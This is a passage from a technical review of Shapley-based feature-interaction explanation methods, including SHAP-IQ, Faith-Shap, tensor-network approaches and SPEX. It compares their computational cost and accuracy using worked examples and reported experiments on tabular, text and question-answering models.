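To measure directly how limiting k affects accuracy, Ren, Li and colleagues used Shapley-Taylor scores with different k to predict the outputs of small networks for tabular data on masked inputs. MLP-5 is a plain network with five layers, and ResMLP-5 adds connections that bypass layers. The table gives the average squared error over all maskings. The column for k = 1 contains their results for the Shapley value, which equals Shapley-Taylor at k = 1.

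| Data and network | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television news, MLP-5 | 125.5 | 182.0 | 177.7 |
| Television news, ResMLP-5 | 130.8 | 236.0 | 252.4 |
| Census, MLP-5 | 55.6 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
| Census, ResMLP-5 | 51.4 | 38.8 | 60.5 |
| Bicycle rentals, MLP-5 | about 11,000 | 7,685 | about 10,000 |
| Bicycle rentals, ResMLP-5 | 7,954 | 5,220 | 5,046 |

Only one of the six networks had its lowest error at k = 3, and both television news networks had theirs at k = 1. The networks may still have interactions among three features, because Shapley-Taylor doesn't fit its scores to all maskings, so a higher limit can make its predictions worse.

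Faith-Banzhaf, by contrast, is the fit that minimizes this error. Its error can't rise as k increases, so it would measure how much error comes from limiting group size.

A higher limit helped clearly when the aim was to find known interactions. Ren, Li and colleagues trained the same two types of network on functions built from ANDs and ORs, and compared the highest-scoring groups with the true ones. The overlap, where 1 means identical lists, was 0.35 for Shapley-Taylor at k = 2 and 0.69 at k = 3. One of their other test functions shows the reason:

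x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆.

At k = 2, the explanation lists the pairs {1, 3} and {4, 6}, but it has to split the interaction among features 3, 4 and 5 into three pairs that score 1/3 each. At k = 3, it lists all three interactions correctly.

Wever and colleagues found some support for a small k when they explained how a learning algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate, affect its performance on held-out data. Interactions among many settings did occur, but single settings and small groups explained most of the improvement from tuning. The "features" here are a few settings of an algorithm, so the result is at most an analogy for the words or patches that a network processes.

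## The cost of computing interactions up to size k, 2020–2026

Many of the measurements on trained networks used only about ten features, because an exact interaction score generally requires the model's output on every combination of masked features. Limiting interactions to size 2 or 3 shortens an explanation but doesn't necessarily reduce the computation, which depends on both the number of scores a method reports and the number of times it runs the model.

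### Scores and model calls

For a fixed limit k, the number of scores grows roughly as n^k instead of 2^n. *INTERACTION TENSOR SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) points out that no algorithm can list all the scores of a general model with less work than this.

Computing only pair scores can still take 2^n model calls for n features. An exact pair score under the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor at k = 2 or Faith-Shap at k = 2 is a weighted sum of the outputs on all 2^n maskings. All the weights are nonzero, so changing any one output changes every pair score. An exact method that uses no other information about the model therefore has to run it on every masking. A sentence of 15 words has 32,768 maskings, which take about five and a half minutes at 10 milliseconds per run. A sentence of 30 words takes 124 days.

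Averaging over replacement values further multiplies the number of predictions. In its experiments, *TT-FSI* used 100 rows of data to fill in the masked features. With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 maskings, so explaining one input this way takes about 105 million predictions.

The Möbius coefficient of a group depends only on maskings in which no feature outside the group is visible, so computing all coefficients up to size k requires only the maskings with at most k visible features. For 100 features and k = 2, this takes 5,051 model calls. The method needs so few calls because it ignores the effects of groups larger than k. For the four-feature AND at k = 3, it runs 15 of the 16 maskings, gets an output of 0 each time, and reports that no group has any effect.

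Shapley-Taylor scores for groups of fewer than k features are Möbius coefficients, which take little computation, but scores for groups of exactly k features depend on the model's outputs for all maskings.

If the model is k-additive, maskings with at most k visible features are enough to compute every measure, because the coefficients for larger groups are zero. Tsai and colleagues show more generally that exact Faith-Shap scores take polynomial time when the largest interaction has a fixed size, even if that size is somewhat above k. But one has to know this size in advance, because small maskings can miss larger interactions. For example, when at most three features are visible, an AND of four or more features gives the same outputs as a model that always outputs 0.

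### Sampling random orderings

Permutation sampling is the simplest way to avoid running the model on every masking. It computes the Shapley-Taylor average over a random sample of orderings instead of all of them. Each ordering gives one discrete derivative for every group of k features.

Different groups share many of the outputs. If the program stores and reuses them, one ordering of 15 features needs 16 different maskings at k = 1, 121 at k = 2 and 576 at k = 3. A lower k therefore reduces the number of calls per ordering, but not the number of maskings that enter the exact score.

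The Shapley interaction index treats a pair of features as a single player, so the two must be adjacent in the ordering. An ordering of 15 features contains 14 adjacent pairs out of 105, and computing their derivatives takes 30 model calls. On average, each pair is adjacent in 2 of 15 orderings, so sampling every pair once takes about 225 calls, compared with 121 for Shapley-Taylor.

Shapley-Taylor scores are complete within each ordering, so the estimate is complete for any number of orderings, but it is still noisy. For a pair in the four-feature AND, a typical error after 100 orderings is 0.037, compared with a true score of 0.167.

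### Fitting the scores to sampled maskings

Faith-Shap allows another approach because its scores are the solution of a weighted least-squares problem. Tsai and colleagues estimate them in three steps:

- Draw maskings at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights in the Faith-Shap definition.
- Run the model on each of them.
- Find the scores that best predict these outputs, under the condition that the prediction is exact for the full and the fully masked input.

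The sampling probabilities already include the weights, so the third step is an ordinary least-squares fit. Each output helps determine all the scores, whereas in permutation sampling it contributes only to the scores of groups whose derivatives contain it.

For 15 words, this rule assigns about a third of all draws to the 30 maskings with one or 14 visible words. Repeating a masking adds no information. SHAP-IQ, a sampling method from 2023, introduced a remedy that *PolySHAP* also uses. If the expected number of draws for a size exceeds the number of maskings of that size, both methods run each of those maskings once and sample only the rest.

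The size limit matters more directly in a regression, because an ordinary fit needs at least about as many outputs as it has unknown scores. With 15 words, there are 120 scores at k = 2 and 575 at k = 3; with 100 words, there are 5,050 and 166,750. The number of operations grows as m · d² + d³ for m outputs and d scores, so if m rises in proportion to d, going from k = 2 to k = 3 with 100 words takes about 36,000 times as much computation. A penalty such as the lasso allows a fit with fewer outputs than scores, but the result then depends on the assumption that most scores are close to zero.

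A theorem by Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter, which *PolySHAP* applies to interactions, says how many samples suffice if one draws the maskings by their leverage scores, a measure of how strongly each masking can influence the fit. With probability 1 − δ, the weighted error is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible error once m is of the order of

d · log(d/δ) + d/(εδ).

Here d is again the number of scores, so for a given accuracy the number of model calls grows only slightly faster than n^k, instead of growing as 2^n. The guarantee applies to the predicted outputs, not the individual scores, and is relative to the best fit with limit k. For a k-additive model, the best error is zero and the fit recovers the scores exactly. For the four-feature AND at k = 2, even the best fit has an error of 0.138, so the estimated scores can differ from the exact ones.

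### Film reviews and bank customers

Tsai and colleagues compared how many model calls three measures need. They explained BERT's predictions on 50 film reviews of 15 words each, and the predictions of a tree-based model with 17 input features about a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. With inputs this small, they could compute the exact scores from all maskings. The table shows how many model calls each measure needed before the average squared error of its pair scores fell below 0.001.

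| Measure | Estimator | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | regression with the lasso | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | random orderings | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index | random orderings | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| Any of the three, exactly | all maskings | 32,768 | 131,072 |

All three estimators need far less computation than the exact method. Tsai and colleagues present the difference between them as an advantage of Faith-Shap, but their test changes the measure and the estimator together, so it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if all three measures used the same estimator. One could also estimate Faith-Shap's pair scores by sampling discrete derivatives, since these scores, like those of the other two measures, are weighted averages of such derivatives. In 2024, KernelSHAP-IQ showed how to estimate the Shapley interaction index by regression.

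Two other choices in the comparison favor Faith-Shap. All measures have the same error threshold, which is easier to reach when scores are smaller, as Faith-Shap's was for "Never" and "forgot". Tsai and colleagues also leave out single-word scores because they are trivial to compute for Shapley-Taylor, which needs one model call per word plus one for the fully masked input. Faith-Shap has to estimate them along with the pair scores, so its advantage would be smaller for a user who wants the whole explanation.

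### SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ

Fumagalli and others presented SHAP-IQ at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 as one sampling method for many measures. It starts from the fact that a linear, symmetric measure with the dummy condition can be written directly in terms of outputs:

I(S) = the sum, over all maskings T, of w · v(T),

where the weight w depends only on the number of visible features and on how many members of S are among them. SHAP-IQ draws a masking T with some probability p, runs the model, and adds w · v(T)/p to the running average of every group's score. The averages are correct in expectation, and a single set of outputs serves Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap's largest groups and the Shapley interaction index at once. Such a set would allow the comparison between measures that the film-review experiment couldn't make.

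In the four-input AND, the full input is the only masking with a non-zero output, and it has a weight of 1/3 in each pair's Shapley interaction score. A method that drew all 16 maskings with equal probability would estimate each score as 0 until it drew the full input, and then far too high. SHAP-IQ gets these scores right from the start because it evaluates all of the smallest and largest maskings.

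Reusing outputs this way makes the estimates vary more from sample to sample, as *PolySHAP* notes for the case k = 1. Permutation sampling subtracts neighbouring outputs before averaging, so their common part cancels immediately. SHAP-IQ adds each output separately, with a positive or negative weight, so the common part cancels only after many draws. Subtracting v(∅) first removes a constant, but not a general rise in the output as more features become visible.

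SVARM-IQ, which Patrick Kolpaczki and others introduced in 2024, reduces this variation by sorting the maskings into strata. For a pair, a stratum contains all maskings that leave visible the same members of the pair and the same number of other features. The method averages the outputs within each stratum, then combines the averages with the appropriate signs and weights. Each model call still updates the estimate for every pair, because a masking belongs to exactly one stratum for each pair. If the output depends only on how many features are visible, as in the AND or the majority function, all outputs in a stratum are equal, so one sample per stratum gives the exact score.

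The number of strata grows quickly. With 14 features, each group of three has 96 strata, so the 364 groups have 34,944 in total. Keeping track of them probably explains why, in the timings *TT-FSI* reports for 14 features at k = 3, SVARM-IQ took 15.5 seconds and plain SHAP-IQ sampling took 0.34 seconds. With 10,000 samples, the two methods had typical errors of 0.15 to 0.40, or 8–20% of the size of the scores. These errors are large for a sample equal to 61% of the 16,384 maskings.

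KernelSHAP-IQ estimates the Shapley interaction index by regression. It first estimates the Shapley values, subtracts their predictions from the outputs, and then fits the pair scores to the remainders. In this fit, a pair contributes minus half its score whenever the masking separates its two members. The Shapley values of the AND predict 1/4 with one visible feature and 3/4 with three, so the remainders are −1/4 and −3/4. Both maskings separate three pairs, so a pair score of q predicts −3q/2 for each. The best fit predicts −1/2 for both, which gives q = 1/3, the exact score. For four features, the maskings with two visible features do not affect the result.

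The Python library shapiq (2024), by Muschalik and others, contains these estimators and methods for exact computation. It also includes a benchmark of value functions from several applications, with precomputed outputs and exact scores, so researchers can compare estimators without rerunning the models. The term "SHAP-IQ exact mode" in *TT-FSI* refers to this library's exact computation, not the SHAP-IQ sampling method.

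### Trees and graph networks

The structure of some models determines which interactions can occur, so computing exact scores doesn't require every masking. A decision tree sends an input to one of its leaves through a series of tests, each on one feature. Its prediction is a sum over leaves, where each leaf adds its value only if the input passes every test on the path to it. Each leaf is therefore a kind of AND among the features on its path. If the path tests six features, the leaf can contribute only to the Möbius coefficients of the 64 subsets of those features.

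TreeSHAP-IQ (Muschalik et al., 2024) uses this to compute exact scores for groups of any size under several measures. It passes through each tree and collects the contributions of the leaves, so the computation grows with the number of leaves, the depth of the tree and the number of scores, but not with 2^n. It works on the trees directly, without a fitted substitute, but it requires a way of masking that follows the tree's structure. For example, when a tree tests a masked feature, the method can follow both branches and weight each by the share of training data that took it.

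The saving can be large. One of the models in *TT-FSI* is a decision tree of depth six for a credit dataset with 20 features. It has at most 64 leaves and so at most 4,096 non-zero Möbius coefficients, while the general method first fills a table with more than a million outputs.

In a graph neural network, the features are the nodes of a graph, such as the atoms of a molecule. Each layer updates a node with information from its direct neighbours, so after two layers a node's representation depends only on nodes at most two steps away. If the last part of the network only sums or averages the node representations and applies a linear function, all the nodes in an interaction must lie within one such neighbourhood. GraphSHAP-IQ, which Muschalik and colleagues presented in 2025 to compute exact scores for graph networks, runs the network only on maskings whose visible nodes all fit inside one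 neighbourhood. These outputs determine every non-zero Möbius coefficient and therefore every measure at every limit k.

For a chain of 30 nodes and a two-layer network, each neighbourhood contains at most five nodes. Of the roughly one billion possible maskings, 432 fit inside at least one neighbourhood. GraphSHAP-IQ works on the network itself and needs at most 2^m model calls for each neighbourhood of m nodes. The advantage disappears in dense graphs or deep networks, where a neighbourhood may cover most of the graph. The argument also fails if the final part of the network is nonlinear, because distant nodes can then interact there.

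Both methods use the model's structure to limit the size of interactions. This is safer than choosing a limit for the reader's convenience, because the model contains no larger interactions. An ordinary language model has no such limit, since every word can influence every other word within a single layer.

### Tensor networks

Another group of methods compresses the table of 2^n outputs. A tensor train assigns two small matrices to each feature, one for when the feature is visible and one for when it is masked. Multiplying the matrices that match S, from the first feature to the last, gives the output v(S). With χ × χ matrices, the whole table takes about 2nχ² numbers. The train is the simplest kind of tensor network, and other kinds connect the small arrays in trees or other shapes.

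The AND needs only 1 × 1 matrices, with a 1 for visible and a 0 for masked, while a sum of single-feature effects needs 2 × 2 matrices. Matrix size therefore does not measure interaction size. An AND of 100 features has the smallest matrices a tensor train can have, but an explanation can give that interaction its own score only if k is at least 100.

Hasegawa and Okada prove that the weights of Shapley-Taylor also fit into a tensor train. If the model and the data distribution have this form too, exact scores can be computed by multiplying matrices, which takes about (log n)² steps on a computer with enough processors. To produce all scores in that time, the number of processors has to grow at least as fast as n^k/(log n)². For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, the problem is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their work is purely theoretical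 and includes no running times. A trained neural network would first have to be converted into a tensor train, and they acknowledge that the matrices needed for an exact conversion may grow exponentially.

TN-SHAP therefore fits a tensor network as a substitute for the original network. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, train the substitute on the original network's outputs near the input, then compute the scores from the substitute alone. They use the diagonal of the cube, where each feature other than those being scored is visible with the same probability t. A tensor train gives the expected output at any t with one multiplication, because each feature's two matrices can be mixed in the proportion set by t. Computing the same expectation with the original network would require averaging over many maskings.

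For a pair in the four-feature AND, four such evaluations at each value of t give the derivative t². This is a polynomial of degree n − 2 = 2, so three values of t determine it, and its integral from 0 to 1 is the Shapley interaction score of 1/3. One score for a group of k features takes 2^k · (n − k + 1) evaluations of the substitute. All pairs among 50 features need about 240,000 evaluations, so once there are few model calls, the number of scores again accounts for most of the computation.

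If the substitute is within ε of the model on every masking, its scores for groups of k features are within 2^k · ε of the exact ones. This bound doubles with each added feature, and Heidari and colleagues also found that accuracy fell with group size in their experiments. They explained a small neural network trained on diabetes data and compared TN-SHAP with KernelSHAP-IQ at a budget of 1,000 model calls. They measured accuracy as cosine similarity to the exact scores, where 1 means the scores are the same up to scale.

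| Group size | TN-SHAP, accuracy | KernelSHAP-IQ, accuracy | TN-SHAP, time without / with fitting | KernelSHAP-IQ, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.980 | 2.8 / 68 ms | 635 ms |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 3.9 / 69 ms | 633 ms |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 5.1 / 71 ms | 738 ms |

Heidari and colleagues report that TN-SHAP is 25 to 1,000 times faster at comparable accuracy. In this table, it is about nine or ten times faster when each input's share of the fitting time is included. Fitting a substitute took about 250 model calls and served 100 neighbouring inputs, so the method is efficient for explaining many similar cases. For groups of three, however, the two methods are comparably inaccurate, and their scores bear little relation to the exact ones.

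The KernelSHAP-IQ results are also hard to explain. The diabetes data have ten features and therefore 1,024 possible maskings, so a regression on 1,000 different maskings should be almost exact. But KernelSHAP-IQ's accuracy for single features fell from 0.990 to 0.980 when the budget rose from 100 calls to 1,000. The sampler may have drawn the same maskings repeatedly, or the estimate and the reference may follow different definitions. Until someone resolves this, the table is weak evidence about how well KernelSHAP-IQ works.

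A substitute that gives good Shapley values can still be too coarse for interactions. In a test with known tensor networks, Heidari and colleagues used matrices of size 3 to imitate a more complex network. The substitute explained 96% of the variation in the exact scores for single features, 90% for pairs and 74% for groups of three. With matrices of size 5, it explained at least 99% in all three cases.

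*TN-SHAP-G* adapts the method to graphs by giving the tensor network the same shape as the input graph. The matrix size χ limits how much information about an interaction between distant nodes can pass through the connections between them, so the method suits models in which nearby nodes interact most. If the graph is a ring, a tensor train that represents the same table generally needs matrices of size about χ², because it has to cut the ring open. On molecules, the fitted substitutes reached a similarity above 0.99 to the exact Shapley values with as few as 50 model calls, using 10 to 100 times fewer calls than sampling methods. The tests with different baselines showed that scores for pairs were less accurate. Unlike GraphSHAP-IQ, the method doesn't need access to the network's structure, but it doesn't guarantee that the substitute is accurate.

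### Faster arithmetic on a full table

*TT-FSI* uses tensor trains to compress the calculation that turns the model's outputs into Faith-Shap scores, rather than the outputs themselves. It takes the full table of 2^n outputs and produces exact scores, without a substitute for the model or any assumption about it.

The calculation first turns the outputs into Möbius coefficients. It goes through the features one at a time and, for each, subtracts the entry without the feature from the entry with it. It then adds Faith-Shap's correction for interactions larger than k. The weight in this correction depends only on the sizes of the group that receives a share and the larger group it comes from, so the program can go through the features once more and keep only two counts, without comparing every pair of groups.

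For 14 features at k = 3, the new method took 25 milliseconds on average, compared with 2 seconds for shapiq's exact computation and 7 seconds for a direct calculation. For 16 features, shapiq ran out of memory because it builds a 2^n × 2^n matrix for n features, and the direct calculation took more than an hour. The new method handled 20 features in 8 seconds. In theory, it is faster than the direct calculation only at k = 4 and above, so the gains at k = 2 and 3 come from a more efficient implementation.

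These times leave out the model calls. According to *TT-FSI*, the running time depends only on the number of features and the limit on group size, which couldn't be true if it included filling the table of model outputs. The claim that the exact method is faster than SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ therefore applies only when the outputs are already available or take almost no time to compute. Sampling methods are meant for models whose outputs are slow to compute. The exact method also needs the full table, which limits it to about 25 features, or 34 million entries.

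The following table summarises the methods that exploit structure.

| Method | What it computes on | Condition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP-IQ | the trees themselves | the model is a sum of decision trees | grows with leaves, depth and number of scores |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | the graph network itself | small neighbourhoods and a linear final part | up to 2^m model calls per neighbourhood of m nodes |
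| Interaction Tensor SHAP | a model in tensor-train form | small matrices | about (log n)² parallel steps |
| TN-SHAP | a fitted substitute | a simple tensor network fits well near the input | about 250 model calls in the tests, then 2^k · (n − k + 1) evaluations per score |
| TN-SHAP-G | a fitted substitute | mostly local interactions on the graph | from 50 model calls in the tests |
| TT-FSI | the network's own outputs | none | 2^n model calls, then about k²n³ · 2^n operations |

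### Using interactions to estimate single-feature values

Interaction scores can also help estimate Shapley values. KernelSHAP's additive fit gives the exact Shapley values if it uses all maskings. With only a sample of maskings, interactions act like noise, because their effect on the estimate depends on which maskings were sampled.

The earlier three-feature model, which outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both visible, has Shapley values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Suppose the sample contains the full input, the fully masked input, and the maskings that show only feature 1, only feature 2, only feature 3, and features 1 and 2 together. The best additive fit gives the features 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, although feature 3 has no effect on the output. If the fit may also use a term for the pair of features 1 and 2, it matches all outputs exactly, with a score of 1 for the pair and 0 for each feature alone.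 Dividing the pair's score equally between its members then gives the correct Shapley values from the same sample.

Guilherme Pelegrina, Leonardo Duarte and Michel Grabisch proposed a method of this kind in 2023. In 2025, Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Eyke Hüllermeier developed it into an approximation by k-additive games. Their method fits a k-additive function to the sampled outputs, computes that function's exact Shapley values, and uses them as estimates for the original model. They proved that for k = 2 and k = 3 the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows to include all maskings.

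*PolySHAP* extends the proof to every k and allows any selection of interaction terms, such as half of all pairs. When it includes all groups up to size k, its fitted terms estimate the Faith-Shap scores. Dividing each term equally among its group's members then recovers the Shapley values. The reader sees only these n values, so a poor choice of k makes the estimates less precise but, unlike in an explanation that reports interactions, does not change what they estimate.

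A common improvement to KernelSHAP turns out to include the pair terms for free. In paired sampling, whenever the sample contains a masking S, it also contains the opposite masking, which shows exactly the features that S hides. With v(∅) set to 0, the fit then depends only on the combination

(v(S) + v(N) − v(opposite of S)) / 2.

For an interaction between two features, this is 1 if S contains both, 1/2 if it contains one and 0 if it contains neither. An additive function that gives each of the two features 1/2 has the same values, so pairwise interactions do not disturb the additive fit when samples are paired. *PolySHAP* proves that paired KernelSHAP and the paired fit with all pair terms always give the same Shapley estimates if the sample is large enough for both. Explicit pair terms therefore bring no benefit with paired sampling, and KernelSHAP can also run on much smaller samples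 because it has only n unknowns.

Interactions among three features do affect the combination. For an AND of three features, it is 1/2 for every partial masking, while the Shapley values predict 1/3 with one visible feature and 2/3 with two. Adding terms for groups of three can correct this mismatch. In the experiments, the paired fit with groups of up to four gave the same estimates as the one with groups of up to three. *PolySHAP* conjectures that, with paired sampling, every even limit gives the same result as the odd limit just below it.

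The experiments covered 15 value functions with 8 to 101 features, taken from tabular models, image classifiers, a DistilBERT sentiment model and synthetic functions, with 30 inputs each and at most 20,000 model calls. With paired sampling, adding all groups of three gave the most accurate Shapley values on five tabular datasets with up to 30 features. The only other method that came close fits boosted decision trees to the sampled outputs and then corrects the remaining error. It did poorly on one synthetic function, and it had an advantage on the tabular data, where the models being explained were also made of trees.

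With about 60 or more features, the gains were modest. With 101 features, there are 166,650 groups of three, more than eight times the largest number of model calls in the experiments, so the fit could include only a small selection of them.

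## Searching for a few large interactions, 2024–2026

A size limit shortens the list of candidate groups, but for long texts the list is still too long to test in full. For 1,000 words and k = 3, it has about 167 million groups. Since 2024, a team based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, has instead assumed that only a few groups have sizeable interactions and that these groups may be of any size. The team then has to find them without testing every candidate.

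### Masking features in pools

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, search for the non-zero Möbius coefficients by masking whole pools of features at once. Suppose a model has six features and contains the four-feature AND of features 1 to 4. Put features 1, 2 and 5 in pool A and features 3, 4 and 6 in pool B, and run the model with both pools visible, with each pool alone, and with neither. The combination

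v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

is the sum of the coefficients of all groups with members in both pools. Here it is 1, from the AND. Now repeat the four runs with one feature always masked. If that feature belongs to the AND, the result drops to 0, and otherwise it stays at 1. Six repetitions reveal the members of the group.

Two interactions can fall into the same sum. If features 5 and 6 also interact, with a coefficient of 2, the sum is 3, and it drops to 2 when feature 1 is masked. A single group could only give 3 or 0, so the value 2 shows that the sum contains more than one interaction. Different pools can separate them. If features 1, 2, 5 and 6 are in one pool and 3 and 4 are in the other, only the AND has members in both, so its coefficient appears alone. Subtracting it from the first sum leaves the coefficient of the pair. This step, called peeling, comes from the decoding of error-correcting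 codes.

Masking several features at a time takes fewer repetitions if no interaction has more than t members. Masking features in groups comes from group testing, which began in the 1940s with a proposal to screen soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples. For K non-zero coefficients among n features, the number of model calls grows as K · n without a size limit and as K · t · log n with a limit of t. In a simulation with 1,000 features and 100 interactions, the method recovered every coefficient from roughly 100,000 of the 2^1000 possible maskings.

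The guarantees assume that the interacting groups are drawn independently at random. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that language breaks this assumption, because words that interact strongly as a pair tend to appear together in larger interactions too. They also needed a few thousand coefficients, out of about a million possible, to reproduce the outputs of three real models with about 20 features almost exactly. A few thousand is still too many for a person to read.

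Noise was the larger obstacle. Errors accumulate in Möbius coefficients, and the many small coefficients that the method treats as zero also act as errors. In 2025 the team wrote that the algorithm fails in practice for this reason.

### The Fourier form of a value function

Kang and colleagues therefore built their next method, SPEX, on a different set of coefficients. The Fourier coefficient F(T) of a group T is

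F(T) = 1/2^n times the sum, over all groups S, of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S),

where |S ∩ T| is the number of members of T that are visible in the masking S. The outputs follow from the coefficients:

v(S) = the sum, over all groups T, of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T).

A Möbius coefficient contributes to the output only when the whole group is visible. A Fourier coefficient F(T) always contributes, but its contribution changes sign whenever one member of the group is masked or unmasked. Because F(T) is an average over all maskings, independent errors in the outputs largely cancel. With 256 outputs, its error is a sixteenth of a single output's.

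The four-feature AND has only one non-zero Möbius coefficient, but all sixteen of its Fourier coefficients are non-zero. Each is 1/16 for groups with an even number of features and −1/16 for the others. Parity, which outputs 1 if an even number of the four features is visible and −1 otherwise, has only one non-zero Fourier coefficient, a coefficient of 1 for the group of all four. All sixteen of its Möbius coefficients are non-zero, and their absolute values grow with group size from 1 to 16.

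| Function of four features | Non-zero Möbius coefficients | Non-zero Fourier coefficients | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| OR | 15 | 16 | 4 |
| Parity | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum of all pairs | 6 | 11 | 2 |

(The counts include the empty group.) The largest group is the same in both forms, because each Möbius coefficient depends only on the Fourier coefficients of that group and the groups that contain it:

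a(S) = (−2)^|S| times the sum of F(T) over all groups T that contain S.

The reverse formula has the same structure, so a function that is k-additive in one form is also k-additive in the other. However, a function can be sparse in one form and not the other. An AND of d features has 2^d nonzero Fourier coefficients, so its Fourier form has few terms only when d is small.

The Banzhaf interaction index of a group S is its Fourier coefficient F(S) multiplied by (−2)^|S|, which gives 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 for a pair in the AND, as before. Faith-Banzhaf with limit k keeps only the Fourier coefficients on up to k features and converts them to Möbius form. SPEX instead keeps the coefficients that are large in value, but converting these to Möbius form can create the same artefacts as a size limit. For example, if a search on the AND found only the eleven coefficients on groups of up to two features,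 the conversion would give the Faith-Banzhaf scores at k = 2, including the negative scores for single features.

### How SPEX finds the coefficients

SPEX begins with eight random sets of features. Each of the 256 ways to combine these sets gives one masking, and the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums of coefficients. Each coefficient F(T) appears in exactly one sum, determined by which of the eight sets share an odd number of features with T. If only a few coefficients are large, many sums contain exactly one large coefficient.

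To identify the group behind a sum, SPEX flips some features in all 256 maskings, hiding them where they were visible and showing them where they were hidden. Suppose a sum of 0.6 comes entirely from the pair "never" and "fails". Flipping only one of these words changes the sum to −0.6. Flipping both, or flipping an unrelated word, leaves it at 0.6. Flipping every word separately would identify the pair but require a new set of 256 maskings for each word.

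SPEX instead flips many words at a time, chosen with an error-correcting code called a BCH code. Each flip yields one sign, and together the signs form a noisy message that identifies the group. About 5 · log₂(n) flips are enough, or 55 for 1,000 words. SPEX does this for three independent choices of the random sets and removes each coefficient it finds. For 1,000 words, this takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls, where 56 counts the 55 flips plus one masking without a flip.

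| Number of features | Model calls of SPEX | Scores at k = 2 | Scores at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,128 | 55 | 175 |
| 30 | 21,504 | 465 | 4,525 |
| 100 | 31,488 | 5,050 | 166,750 |
| 1,000 | 43,008 | 500,500 | 166,667,500 |

The method's main advantage is that the number of calls grows very slowly with input length. The search has little benefit for short inputs, because ten features have only 1,024 maskings, so one could run them all, and with 30 features a regression can fit all groups of up to three. When the input is short enough, Kang and colleagues suggest listing the small groups and fitting their Fourier coefficients directly.

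The code also reintroduces a kind of size limit. Its basic version is guaranteed to find the right group only if the number of wrong signs plus the number of members is at most five, so it can tolerate three wrong signs for a pair but none for a group of five. A refined decoder does somewhat better, but larger groups remain harder to find. Kang and colleagues chose five because the interactions they found mostly had fewer than five members. Their searches are therefore weak evidence that larger interactions are absent.

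### How much of the output each group size explains

The main experiments used DistilBERT on film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small generative model, on two question-answering datasets. Questions in DROP require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and the features were words. Questions in HotpotQA require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features were sentences.

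The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs across random maskings that an explanation reproduces. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and a negative R² is worse than always predicting the average output. The columns for k come from Faith-Banzhaf, which gives the Banzhaf values at k = 1.

| Model and input | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
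| DistilBERT, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
| DistilBERT, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| DistilBERT, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| Llama on DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| Llama on DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | – | – | 0.55 |
| Llama on HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Llama on HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
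| Llama on HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |

SPEX was clearly better than single-feature scores on long inputs, where the measures with k = 2 or more were too slow to run. Where those measures could run, k = 2 or 3 did about as well as SPEX, and k = 3 did better than SPEX on HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences.

These figures also measure the sizes of the interactions, because squared Fourier coefficients add up to the variance of the outputs. The gain in R² from k − 1 to k is the share of the variance that belongs to groups of exactly k features. In the four-feature AND, the fifteen non-empty groups have equal shares, so R² is 4/15 at k = 1, 10/15 at k = 2 and 14/15 at k = 3. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, single words account for 84% of the variance, pairs for 12% and groups of three for 3%. For HotpotQA with 8 to 15 sentences, the shares are 38% for single sentences,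 25% for pairs, 14% for groups of three and 7% for groups of four. Most of the remaining 16% probably belongs to groups of five or more sentences, since the samples covered most of the possible maskings. A limit of k = 2 therefore leaves out little of the variance for short reviews but more than a third for HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts.

The test weights all maskings equally, which favours Faith-Banzhaf over the Shapley value and Faith-Shap. Estimated Shapley values had an R² of −17.3 on the longest reviews, which Kang and colleagues call unsurprising because Shapley values serve a different purpose.

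On reviews of more than a thousand words, SPEX found 82 coefficients on average, and they explained 71% of the variation. This doesn't establish that the outputs are sparse, because the other 29% may come from many small coefficients or from groups that the search can't decode. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX needed 370 coefficients on average, or 37% of all possible groups.

### Interactions in questions and puzzles

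HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. In one context of 128 sentences, SPEX ranked the interaction of the three labelled sentences first among the groups of three. Over the whole dataset, its top ten interactions matched the labels better than those of Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at k = 3. But the labels don't show how the sentences combine. The matching score is the share of a group's members that are labelled, so a list of individual labelled sentences would score perfectly despite containing no interactions.

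A larger example comes from a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suspect the model over-fitted to the familiar version of the puzzle.

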